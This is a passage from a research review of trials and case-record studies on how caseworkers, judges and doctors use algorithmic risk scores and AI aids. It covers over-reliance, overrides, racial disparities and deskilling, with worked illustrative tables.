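*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When a risk score appeared beside the usual case records, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided services to more of them. Little changed for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

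One trial found no increase in how often staff acted on high-scoring children and the other found a clear increase, yet both found signs that children were safer. An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 100 high-scoring children, 20 are in serious danger, and staff without an aid act on 40 of the 100, chosen no better than by chance.

| | Children staff act on | In danger and reached | In danger and missed | Not in danger but acted on |
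|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an aid | 40 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| With an aid: same number, better chosen | 40 | 14 | 6 | 26 |
| With an aid: more children, chosen no better | 70 | 14 | 6 | 56 |

Each agency with an aid reaches six more children in danger. A manager at the first who checked only whether staff acted on high scores would conclude that the aid had changed nothing. The second would look more responsive to the scores, but it also intervenes with 30 more families than before, most of them needlessly. A study that measured only harm to children would rate the two agencies equally. Northampton's results may combine both patterns.

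The decisions also differed. Colorado's hotline teams had to investigate some allegations whatever the score, and could not investigate others because what the caller described did not legally count as abuse or neglect. A child with a long history and a trivial new report could score 20, and the team would still have no legal ground to act. Supervisors choosing where to look more closely probably have more freedom to follow a score.

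Hospital records are stronger evidence than new reports, which depend on someone noticing a problem and calling. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might have reported, so more placements could reduce later reports even if some placements were unnecessary. Hospital records avoid most of this problem.

The rise in placements could also create data feedback. If Northampton's score predicts placement, as the Colorado scores do, the additional placements would make it look more accurate, whether or not those children needed to leave home.

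### Douglas County and the size of trial required

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran the Douglas County trial. Grimon and Mills describe it as randomly assigning which teams could see scores on which days, so a family reported twice might have its score shown once and withheld once. This design is simple to run and suits testing whether a score changes the immediate decision. It is less suited to measuring what happens to a child over the following year, because many children in the comparison group will have had a score shown at some point.

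A trial of this kind also needs a very large number of reports if scores rarely change decisions. The Douglas County transcripts contain two clear cases of a score changing a decision among 207 reports, though some of those reports went to teams without scores. If seeing scores raised the share of reports that a county investigates from 30 to 31 percent, researchers would need about 66,000 reports to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the change. The larger county in Grimon and Mills's trial received 8,309 reports in 17 months, so it would take about eleven years to receive that many. Detecting a change of 5 percentage points would require only about 2,600 reports.

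A trial needs more reports if it assigns scores by team and day, because reports that the same people discuss on the same morning tend to have similar outcomes. With five reports per meeting and a modest correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, the trial would need about 20 percent more reports.

A finding of no effect on the investigation rate in one suburban county would therefore not rule out effects that matter to many families. The rate would also hide changes that cancel out, as when a team investigates one child because of a high score and closes another child's report because of a low one. The Colorado hospital records could show a better choice of children to investigate even if the rate stayed the same.

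### One judge in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions about defendants before trial. It uses a defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money to be released, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge received the assessment only at randomly selected hearings. Kosuke Imai and colleagues first analysed this trial, which followed a single judge.

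In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used interim data from the trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the tool, and the tool alone. The judge departed from the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases, usually by choosing a signature bond when the tool recommended cash bail. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate.

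Randomisation allows a comparison of accuracy despite selective labels, because the two groups should contain about the same share of defendants who would stay out of trouble if released.

| Decision and result | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 55 | 53 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 15 | 13 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 30 | 34 |

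With the recommendation, the judge makes two fewer errors of leniency, since 13 defendants commit a crime on a signature bond instead of 15. The judge also gives signature bonds to two fewer defendants who would have committed no crime. Those two must now have cash bail instead, which adds two errors of severity and leaves the total number of errors unchanged. This calculation gives the difference in errors between the two groups, but not the total number of errors in either.

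The tool alone is harder to assess, because no group of defendants had their bail set by the tool without a judge. When the tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the records include how the defendant behaved under the bond. When the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail, they don't, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the range of possible results. They found that the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who would have committed no crime. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse.

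Agreement with the tool therefore rose without any detectable gain in accuracy. McLaughlin and Spiess's account of blame predicts this result, since a judge who fears criticism may follow a recommendation without learning from it. Alternatively, the judge may have used the recommendation to settle close cases, where either decision was about as likely to be right. The trial cannot distinguish these explanations, and a net change in agreement does not by itself establish automation bias.

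Like the Colorado teams, the Dane County judge had information that the tool lacked, because a judge hears things at a hearing that are missing from a formula based on age and criminal history. Having such information therefore doesn't by itself explain why the Colorado tool helped and the Dane County tool didn't. Other differences might matter. Colorado's tool gave a score without proposing an action, and several people discussed each case, for about 20 minutes on average. The Dane County result also comes from a single judge, who may not be typical. Another judge might have gained more from the same assessment, or made more errors by following it.

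### Advice that caseworkers ignored

In an early Swiss trial, Stefanie Behncke, Markus Frölich and Michael Lechner studied a system that predicted how unemployed people would fare in different support programmes. A randomly selected group of caseworkers in the employment offices could use the system. They could still choose any programme, and they largely ignored the predictions.

When staff ignore an aid, a trial can't show whether its advice was good. The Swiss result is therefore evidence about reliance, not evidence that the predictions were wrong. It isn't clearly evidence of algorithm aversion either, because we don't know whether the advice deserved more weight. When caseworkers ignore the advice, their decisions at least stay nearly independent of the system, which makes those decisions better training data.

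### When the same staff decide with and without the aid

In both Colorado trials and in Dane County, the same people decided cases with the aid and cases without it, so differences in skill between individuals cannot explain the result. But anything they learn from the aid, or forget because of it, also affects their decisions in the control group.

In the invented agency from the discussion of the four effects, caseworkers got 80 of 100 cases right before they had the aid, and 82 right with it after a year. A trial that then withheld the aid from randomly chosen cases would compare the 82 with how many the same caseworkers could by then get right without it.

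| Change in unaided skill over the year | Right with the aid | Right without it | Benefit the trial reports | Benefit over never having the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill declines | 82 | 76 | +6 | +2 |
| Skill stays the same | 82 | 80 | +2 | +2 |
| Skill improves | 82 | 82 | 0 | +2 |

In the first row, the trial's estimate is three times the true benefit because the aid has made the comparison group worse. In the last row, the trial shows no benefit because the caseworkers apply what they have learned from the aid to all their cases. In a real trial, staff would use the aid on only some of their cases, so these distortions would probably be smaller.

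Grimon and Mills acknowledge the last possibility and call their estimate conservative, because any learning would also have helped the control group. The estimate is conservative only if workers learned something useful. If they read family histories less carefully because the tool usually summarised them, the estimate would be too favourable.

The researchers tested for learning by comparing children who entered the trial at different times, and found no sign that learning had narrowed the benefit. This is reassuring about sudden changes, but the gap between two groups stays the same if both improve or worsen by the same amount. They also found no sign that children in the control group fared worse on days when the team saw more scores for other families. That test measured only whether the tool drew attention away from the control group on the same day, so it would not detect a habit that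 formed over months.

The workers had limited exposure to the scores. About 170 people rotated through the teams, and randomisation withheld roughly half of the scores. Based on the county's figures, an average worker would have seen scores on about a hundred reports in 17 months, fewer than two a week. A small permanent team that saw every score would gain experience much faster.

Ben-Michael and colleagues face the same problem more directly, because all their data come from one judge. Their method assumes that the judge's current decision is unaffected by whether the judge saw recommendations in earlier cases. To make this assumption more credible, they use only each defendant's first arrest in the data and cite earlier tests that found no evidence against it. Using first arrests prevents a defendant's previous hearing from affecting the result, but the judge could still remember what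 the tool tends to recommend.

The Swiss trial assigned the system by caseworker, which avoids much of this problem. But colleagues can still discuss what they have seen, and researchers need many caseworkers to balance differences in skill. Assigning the system by office would limit such conversations but would require more offices than most agencies have. Measuring the skill effect would still require the staggered withdrawal that Wang and Baiocchi propose.

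### Retraining on the decisions from a trial

None of the five trials tested what happens when developers retrain an aid on decisions it has influenced. Developers trained the model in Grimon and Mills's trial on about 500,000 records of children in reports from 2010 to 2014, long before anyone in the county saw a score. The benefits Grimon and Mills found therefore came from a tool trained on unaided decisions.

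Their trial does include some feedback through the tool's inputs, because 42 percent of the children appeared in another report during the trial, when the first decision could already affect their score. Because each household stayed in the same trial group, the results for children with scores include any benefit or harm from this feedback within the study period. Seventeen months is a short time for such feedback, though, and the effects of the first and second scores would be hard to separate.

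The same trials could supply data for a test of retraining. Developers could train one model on decisions that staff made with scores and another on decisions made without them, using the same number of cases for each, and compare how well the two models predict hospital injuries. If the first model did worse, or gave more weight to a family's past contact with the agency without predicting injuries any better, that would be evidence that the aid had begun to distort its own training data. The control group's decisions would not be fully independent of the scores, since the same workers had been seeing scores on other families, so the comparison could understate the distortion. Removals would also be scarce, at about 3.5 percent of the children in the control group, so developers would probably have to combine data from several counties.

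## Case records from tools in daily use

Once every professional in an agency has a tool, there is no control group, and researchers have to work from the agency's records. Comparing records from before and after the launch can mislead, because agencies often adopt a tool together with new laws, staff or budgets. Researchers therefore look for cases where something other than the merits determined what the professional saw or who made the decision.

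| What separates the cases | What researchers compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold | Cases just above and just below the score at which the recommendation changes | The result applies only to cases near the threshold |
| A date of introduction | The change in decisions on cases that the tool covers and on cases that it doesn't | Something else may have changed for one group at the same time |
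| A technical fault | Cases in which the fault altered or hid the score and similar cases in which it did not | The fault may affect some kinds of case more than others |
| The choice of judge | Judges who receive similar cases by chance | Judges on different shifts may see different defendants |

### Kentucky's bail law

Kentucky has used some form of algorithm in pretrial decisions since the 1970s, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. In June 2011 the state required judges to consider a defendant's risk level when setting bail and recommended that they not demand money from defendants at low or moderate risk.

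In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. Judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, possibly because some defendants who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose, and racial disparities did not change. The changes in bail and release then eroded as judges returned to their previous habits.

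This looks like a habituation effect, but confirming it would require a comparison of long-serving judges with newly appointed ones at the same date.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a score. This was possible because Kentucky's judges already had access to risk levels before June 2011, and the method of calculating them did not change. The comparison group was high-risk defendants, who got no lenient recommendation before or after the law. Relative to them, lenient decisions rose by 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants between 2011 and 2013, and by about 40 percent for defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk.

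These figures could be too high, because the law also told judges to look at the risk level, which some had previously ignored. To measure this, Albright examined bail decisions at the line between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. Any jump in bail decisions there comes from judges reading the level. By comparing the jump before and after the law, she estimated that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80 percent of cases.

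Suppose judges made 50 lenient decisions in 100 borderline cases before the law and 70 afterwards, a rise of 40 percent. If 5 of the extra 20 came from judges reading the risk level for the first time, the recommendation would account for the other 15, a rise of 30 percent. These numbers are invented, but Albright's range for borderline cases is also 30 to 40 percent. Her estimate fell from 50 percent in the March 2024 version of her analysis to 40 percent in the November 2024 version.

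Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. A judge learns nothing new about them from a "low risk" label, yet lenient decisions in these cases rose by about 15 percentage points. She concludes that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face if a released defendant caused trouble, as McLaughlin and Spiess's theory predicts.

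The later erosion doesn't fit this explanation easily. If a recommendation protects judges from blame, the protection should last as long as the recommendation does. Judges may have discovered that it protected them less than they expected. Albright's data end in 2013, so they cannot show whether this happened.

Removing a recommendation may affect decisions as much as adding one. Albright cites a 2024 study in which Hausman found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50 percent after the agency removed recommendations to release people. But the agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the removal may not explain the whole fall.

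### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia tested risk scores in the late 1990s and adopted them statewide in 2002. The state used them in its sentencing guidelines for two groups. The guidelines could recommend an alternative to jail or prison for people convicted of nonviolent felonies if their score was low. For sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants on either side of the risk-score cutoffs. Nonviolent offenders who scored just low enough for an alternative sentence were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were 34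 percent longer. Defendants with such close scores should be very similar, so the recommendation probably caused most of the difference. Even so, fewer than half of those recommended for an alternative sentence received one.

In Virginia, the incarceration rate across all nonviolent offenders did not change, but judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The Colorado hotline teams also kept their overall numbers steady while choosing different cases, and children there seem to have been safer.

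The defendants' age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but judges have long been more lenient with them because they consider them less to blame. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points compared with older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Judges who spared a young defendant incarceration may have judged the risk correctly and decided that something else mattered more, so their departures from the recommendations are poor evidence of algorithm aversion.

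Stevenson and Doleac also found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, so it had not hidden a benefit by making high-risk people more likely to reoffend. Another limit was that reoffending is hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, their models explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended.

Judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find them useful. Less use may have been better for Black defendants in some courts. The researchers found no increase in racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where the scores seemed to have the most influence. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score, a pattern that resembles selective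 adherence.

The state had designed the sex offender scores only to permit longer sentences, yet sentences for sex offenders became shorter overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest one possible explanation, that a low score gave judges political protection if they were lenient and the person later reoffended. Many judges had told them in interviews that judges face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended. This explanation fits Albright's account of blame in Kentucky.

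*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which drew on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that judges selectively cited risk scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive conditions. A judge's reference to a score in a case file is therefore weak evidence that the score influenced the decision.

### Which judges override well

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured whether individual judges were right to depart from the aid, which neither the Kentucky nor the Virginia study did. The study covered 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. They overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release a defendant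 and 54 percent of recommendations to detain one, or 18 percent overall.

A simple count of bad outcomes would be unfair to lenient judges, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85 percent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 85 percent with the lowest scores:

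effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released

Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. A positive result means the judge did worse than the algorithm. A judge who overrides recommendations only because she prefers a different release rate gets a result of zero, since she still ranks defendants as the algorithm does.

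The second term is hard to measure because of selective labels. The judge had jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released, so the records don't show how they would have behaved if freed. Angelova and colleagues estimated these missing outcomes, which they could do because defendants arrested at the same time and place got their judge more or less by chance.

In an invented example, one judge releases 80 percent of defendants with scores up to a certain level, and 12 percent of those released commit misconduct. A more lenient judge releases 90 percent of a similar group, and 14 percent of those released commit misconduct. Extending the line through these two points gives an estimated misconduct rate of 16 percent if a judge released everyone, including the people who were actually jailed. The researchers drew such lines through the results of many judges, and did this at a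 range of score cutoffs.

Without this step, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether one assumed the best or the worst about every jailed defendant. The method assumes that the pattern among the judges continues up to a release rate of 100 percent, which is fairly safe here because many judges released nearly all of the low-scoring defendants.

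Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than they would have by overriding at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. The later journal version gives the same 90 and 10 percent figures.

The better judges had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to have been how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which is only weakly related to risk. In a survey, they also gave more importance to demographic factors such as race,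 while the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more unrelated, low-risk defendants. Misconduct did not detectably change. One vivid case can therefore lead a judge to depart from good advice in later cases, even when the aid has made no error.

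These results don't necessarily contradict those from Dane County, where Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, because the two teams made different comparisons. The Dane County researchers tested the tool's recommendations as they stood. Angelova and colleagues tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants, after adjusting its threshold to match each judge. A tool that ranks people well can still do worse than a judge if its threshold is too strict.

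The city's judges also had little chance to get more information than the algorithm had. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, and they usually asked the defendant no questions. The result may therefore not apply to hotline teams, who have the caller's description. The method also would not work for Virginia's sentencing decisions, because a sentencing judge may consider blame as well as risk, whereas the city's bail judges could legally consider only the risk of misconduct.

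A court could not easily use the results to give its best judges more freedom, because the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the top 10 percent reliably, even with more than three years of data.

### The scoring fault in Allegheny County

The child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. The tool uses county records about the people named in a report to produce a score from 1 to 20. A call screener considers the score together with the caller's account and recommends whether to investigate. For the highest scores, investigation is the default, and a supervisor must approve any decision to close the report.

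After the launch, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high for some families and too low for others. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown. They found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

In a later analysis of the same fault, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that staff decisions had moved closer to the tool's assessments after the launch. Staff therefore used the scores but resisted some of the wrong ones, which is much better evidence of sound judgement than a high override rate would be. They could read the family's records and the caller's account, so they may have noticed when a score did not fit.

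The result was weaker where staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a report. They still departed from wrong scores in these cases, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found a slight automation bias. The approval rule makes it harder to act on a doubt, so some staff may have noticed a mistake but let the investigation go ahead anyway.

Errors in older, paper-based aids have also influenced decisions. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases where someone had miscalculated the recommendation under sentencing guidelines. These errors, whether too high or too low, changed the sentences judges imposed. This is compatible with the Allegheny result, because people can follow wrong advice less often than right advice and still follow some of it.

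In the Allegheny case, a score counted as wrong only if it differed from what the model would have produced with the correct inputs. If the model itself underrated the danger to infants, an infant's score would still count as correct, and staff who followed it would seem to have done nothing wrong. A sudden software fault like Allegheny's may also be easier to notice than a bias present in every score since the launch.

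### Racial disparities

In a 2023 manuscript, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan found that the Allegheny tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in screening decisions, case openings and removals from home, according to a summary by Haim and Vaithianathan. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children screened in. The gap in the workers' actual decisions was 9 points.

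Both findings can be true because they rest on different comparisons. The first compares decisions made with the tool to those made before it existed, and the second compares them to what the tool would have decided alone. Staff and tool together may have treated families more evenly than either would have alone. Still, a smaller gap does not show that the county investigated the right children. To establish that, researchers would need evidence of harm that does not depend on the county's decisions, like the hospital records in Grimon and Mills's trial.

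Haim and Vaithianathan describe a 2024 study of 121 US counties in which Eiermann found that risk scoring narrowed racial gaps but may have increased intervention in low-income families. The tools in that study were used after a report had been screened in, so the results may not apply to hotlines.

### A score that appeared only in the morning

The western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied introduced its tool on 16 December 2021. Its screening teams, each with a supervisor and up to three caseworkers, discussed up to four reports in each one-hour session. Because of a limitation in the case system, only the morning sessions could display the score, so the afternoon sessions could in principle show what the same workforce would have decided without it.

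Haim and Vaithianathan assembled about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each covering one child in one report, but their main regressions use only 6,845 of them. The county's timestamps were also too unreliable to separate morning sessions from afternoon ones before the launch. This is a serious problem because the researchers need to know how the two differed when neither had the score. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was 11 for both. The tool may have caused that gap, or the gap may have existed before the launch.

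Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the tool led teams to screen in fewer low-risk children and had no effect on higher-risk ones. Their two sets of estimates only partly support this.

| Risk band | Change in screen-in rate when staff used the score (6,845 records) | Change when the score was available (22,792 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −2 points | −4 points |
| Low | −9 points | −4 points |
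| High | −4 points | +5 points |

These figures combine coefficients from the models with the most controls. Supervisors could choose whether to consult the score and may have done so more often in difficult cases, so comparing cases by whether the score was available is fairer in principle. That comparison suggests that teams investigated more high-risk children when they could see scores. The estimates in both columns are imprecise, so both patterns are uncertain.

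The display itself may have had a small effect. The county did not recommend any action, but it coloured the scores from green to red. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports on either side of each colour change. Most changes made no difference, but teams investigated more often when a score passed from orange to red and, unexpectedly, less often when it rose past the lowest boundary. With several boundaries and outcomes tested, one or two such differences could easily be due to chance.

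Haim and Vaithianathan also write that the tool's effects were concentrated in the early months and then faded, but they give no separate estimates for different periods. Recorded use of the tool rose over the same time. An agency that measured only how often staff opened the score would have thought the tool was gaining influence.

Haim and Vaithianathan offer several explanations. Staff may have stopped paying attention to the scores they opened, or the tool may have become less accurate as circumstances changed after the pandemic. Staff may also have learned from the tool and applied those lessons in afternoon sessions too, which would shrink the difference without any loss of benefit. But most of them screened reports only a few times a month, and Haim and Vaithianathan doubt that staff could have learned much from such limited use.

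### When fading reliance is a loss

As staff come to rely less on the aid, they override it more often. Whether this helps depends on which cases they override. For a decision with two possible answers, overriding improves results only if the aid is wrong in more than half of those cases. The table shows an invented example in which the aid is right in 80 of 100 cases.

| Overrides per 100 cases | Correct decisions if staff choose overrides at random | Correct decisions if staff choose well |
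|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 74 | 86 |
| 20 | 68 | 84 |
| 40 | 56 | 74 |

The staff in the last column first override the cases where they have the best reason to doubt the aid, and 8 of their first 10 overrides correct an error. By the time they have overridden 40 cases, they have corrected 17 errors but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Reliance on the aid can therefore fall too far even among people with good judgement. Among people who override at random, each further override adds errors on average.

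Relying less on the tool would probably lead to worse decisions by most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, though it could improve those of the best 10 percent. Evidence from other fields mostly resembles the results for the majority of judges. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which hiring managers who often overrode a test ended up with worse recruits, and another in which most doctors' departures from guidelines on a heart condition had no measurable justification. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, possibly because they knew more.

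In Allegheny County, staff departed from the score more often when it was wrong, so a rule forcing them to follow it would have removed a safeguard. Whether judges in Virginia were right to spare young defendants with high scores depends partly on whether one cares only about preventing crime or also thinks young people deserve less blame.

As professionals rely on an aid less, its advice also has less influence on the data used to retrain it, as the earlier calculation of reliance and retraining showed. An agency may therefore have to accept some immediate errors to keep its training data independent of the aid. Independent decisions can still be biased, though. In Virginia, Black and white defendants with equal scores received different sentences.

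Treating a falling rate of agreement between staff and the tool as a fault in itself would be the worst response. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a dilemma in which a purely advisory tool stops having an effect and a binding one removes the discretion it was supposed to support. If a county made high scores binding because staff had lost interest, it would restore reliance on the tool even in cases where staff had good reason to disagree.

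### Colonoscopies without AI

Staff who rely less on an aid also need to be able to do the work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested whether experienced doctors kept that ability. They studied 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. The date of each examination then determined whether the doctor used the AI, so the same doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without it.

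The researchers measured the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They compared the three months before the introduction with the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

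Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of 6 percentage points in examinations without AI, although the 95 percent interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, this would be a skill effect, and more worrying than the one in Vicente and Matute's tissue experiments. The novices in those experiments picked up one particular mistake, whereas these doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and may have become worse at searching in general.

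The comparison is between two periods and includes no doctors who were still without the AI in the later months, which is the weakness Wang and Baiocchi warn about. Patients in those months may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, such as age and sex, but could not adjust for everything.

The third row of the table gives some support to this explanation. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Polyp-detection systems usually raise detection rates, so the drop suggests something else had changed, such as the mix of patients. Deskilling could also explain the drop if doctors had begun to search less carefully both with and without the AI.

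A heavier workload is another possible explanation. The study includes 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction and 1,382 from the three months after, an increase of 74 percent. If the same doctors were that much busier, fatigue or haste could have reduced detection on all their examinations without any loss of skill, and cutting the workload would reverse the decline.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. It seems more likely that the doctors became less attentive than that they lost knowledge, and their attention might recover after a few weeks without the AI. Researchers could test this by measuring the doctors' detection rates during those weeks, alongside rates at centres that had never used the system.

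## Observation of and interviews with frontline staff

Case records show how often staff depart from an aid's advice but rarely why, so researchers have recorded caseworkers' meetings and interviewed staff about how they use scores. More recent studies examine how social workers and asylum officials check text that a language model has written for them.

### High, low and middling scores in Douglas County

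Douglas County filmed 52 meetings of its screening teams soon after it introduced its tool, but saved only 41 recordings properly, each covering one to ten reports. The teams spent between one and 40 minutes on a report. On average, they spent about three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new report, three on their first discussion, and less than two on everything else, including the score.

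Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and dismissed those in the middle, which one caseworker called "useless". After a long discussion of one difficult report, a team uncovered its score, an 8, and took it to mean that the tool's result was as inconclusive as their discussion. But fewer than 5 percent of children with scores that low were likely to be removed from home within two years. The team seems to have read a middle score as a medium risk, but the scale only ranks children against one another, and most of them are at low risk.

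The screen also showed the predicted removal rate for every score, so a team could have agreed on a level of risk that justified a visit. No team in the transcripts did this, and caseworkers talked only about the score. Their impatience with middling scores was partly reasonable, because the predicted rates differed little among those scores.

Besides the report about the lacerations, Eiermann and colleagues found one other report in which a high score changed the decision. It alleged sexual abuse, and the team first closed it because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said she was not comfortable closing it. The team messaged the colleagues handling the open case about the new allegation and proposed a single investigation. The score gave no information about the allegation, but it prompted the team to check that someone would speak to the family.

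Both changes were towards investigation. This fits a tentative result from the county's randomised trial, in which teams that could see scores were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk children. It also fits McLaughlin and Spiess's account of blame, since closing a report is harder to defend when it has a score of 20.

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether the teams' decisions followed the scores and found no reliable relationship. In their logistic regression, each extra point on the score lowered the odds of an investigation by about 2 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the estimate is imprecise. Its 95 percent interval allows a ten-point rise in the score to cut the odds by about 60 percent or raise them by almost 80 percent.

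They take this result as confirmation that scores rarely changed minds, but it is weak evidence for that. If teams had based their first judgement on the family's history, their decisions would have followed the scores even if nobody had looked at the scores. The result suggests instead that teams decided mainly on the new report, which the tool did not use.

### Explaining a score away

When a score differed from their decision, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the tool. This could be confirmation bias or a sound use of facts the tool lacked. One way to tell is to check whether the tool already had the facts they relied on.

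| What the team said | Did the tool have this information? | Is it a good reason to depart from the score? |
|---|---|---|
| The child was hurt in a fight with her mother | No | Yes |
| Social workers or a counsellor were already helping the family | Caseworkers believed not | Yes. The risk may be high, but a new investigation might add little |
| The old allegations concerned a parent with whom the child no longer stayed overnight | It had the allegations, but not the new living arrangements | Yes, if the caller was right about where the child slept |
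| The problems behind a score of 19 were "from the past", and the agency had already looked into them | Yes, the score summarises such history | Only weakly, because past reports predict removal even after an agency has closed them |
| The score was low because the family's only history was a drink-driving charge | No, it did not use parents' criminal records | No, although the team's worry about more recent trouble may have been right |

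Most of these reasons are sound, so it would be unfair to call the discussions excuses. The last two rows show how a team could reach a sensible decision while misunderstanding the tool. All the caseworkers had three hours of training on it, but some admitted they had not read the materials, and others did not know which records went into the score.

The teams looked for faults in a score only when it disagreed with them, which is evidence of a confirmation effect. One caseworker said, "If your decision is supported, you're good." If the teams had only been making up for gaps in the tool's information, they would also have doubted the scores they agreed with. When a tool has no information about a child's injury, a low score that supports closing the report is as poorly informed as a high score that opposes it.

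Teams may also leave a score they agree with unchallenged because they are busy and it will not change what they do. That silence does harm only if the score makes the team more confident than it should be, and the transcripts do not measure confidence. An experiment could settle this by giving similar teams the same report with either a low or a high score and asking them to list what the tool had missed. If teams listed more gaps when they disagreed with the score, their criticism would depend on the disagreement and not on the gaps.

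Caseworkers knew that researchers were watching the meetings. Eiermann and colleagues doubt that this made much difference, because the caseworkers chatted freely about their private lives and did not know what the researchers would look for. The researchers found no objection to the tool in principle and no sign that caseworkers saw it as a threat to their authority.

### Correcting a score and ignoring it

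Call screeners in Allegheny County described similar corrections when Cheng and colleagues interviewed them. They said they assessed the whole case and adjusted for what the algorithm missed. Cheng and colleagues think this explains why the workers' decisions showed a smaller racial gap than the algorithm alone would have produced.

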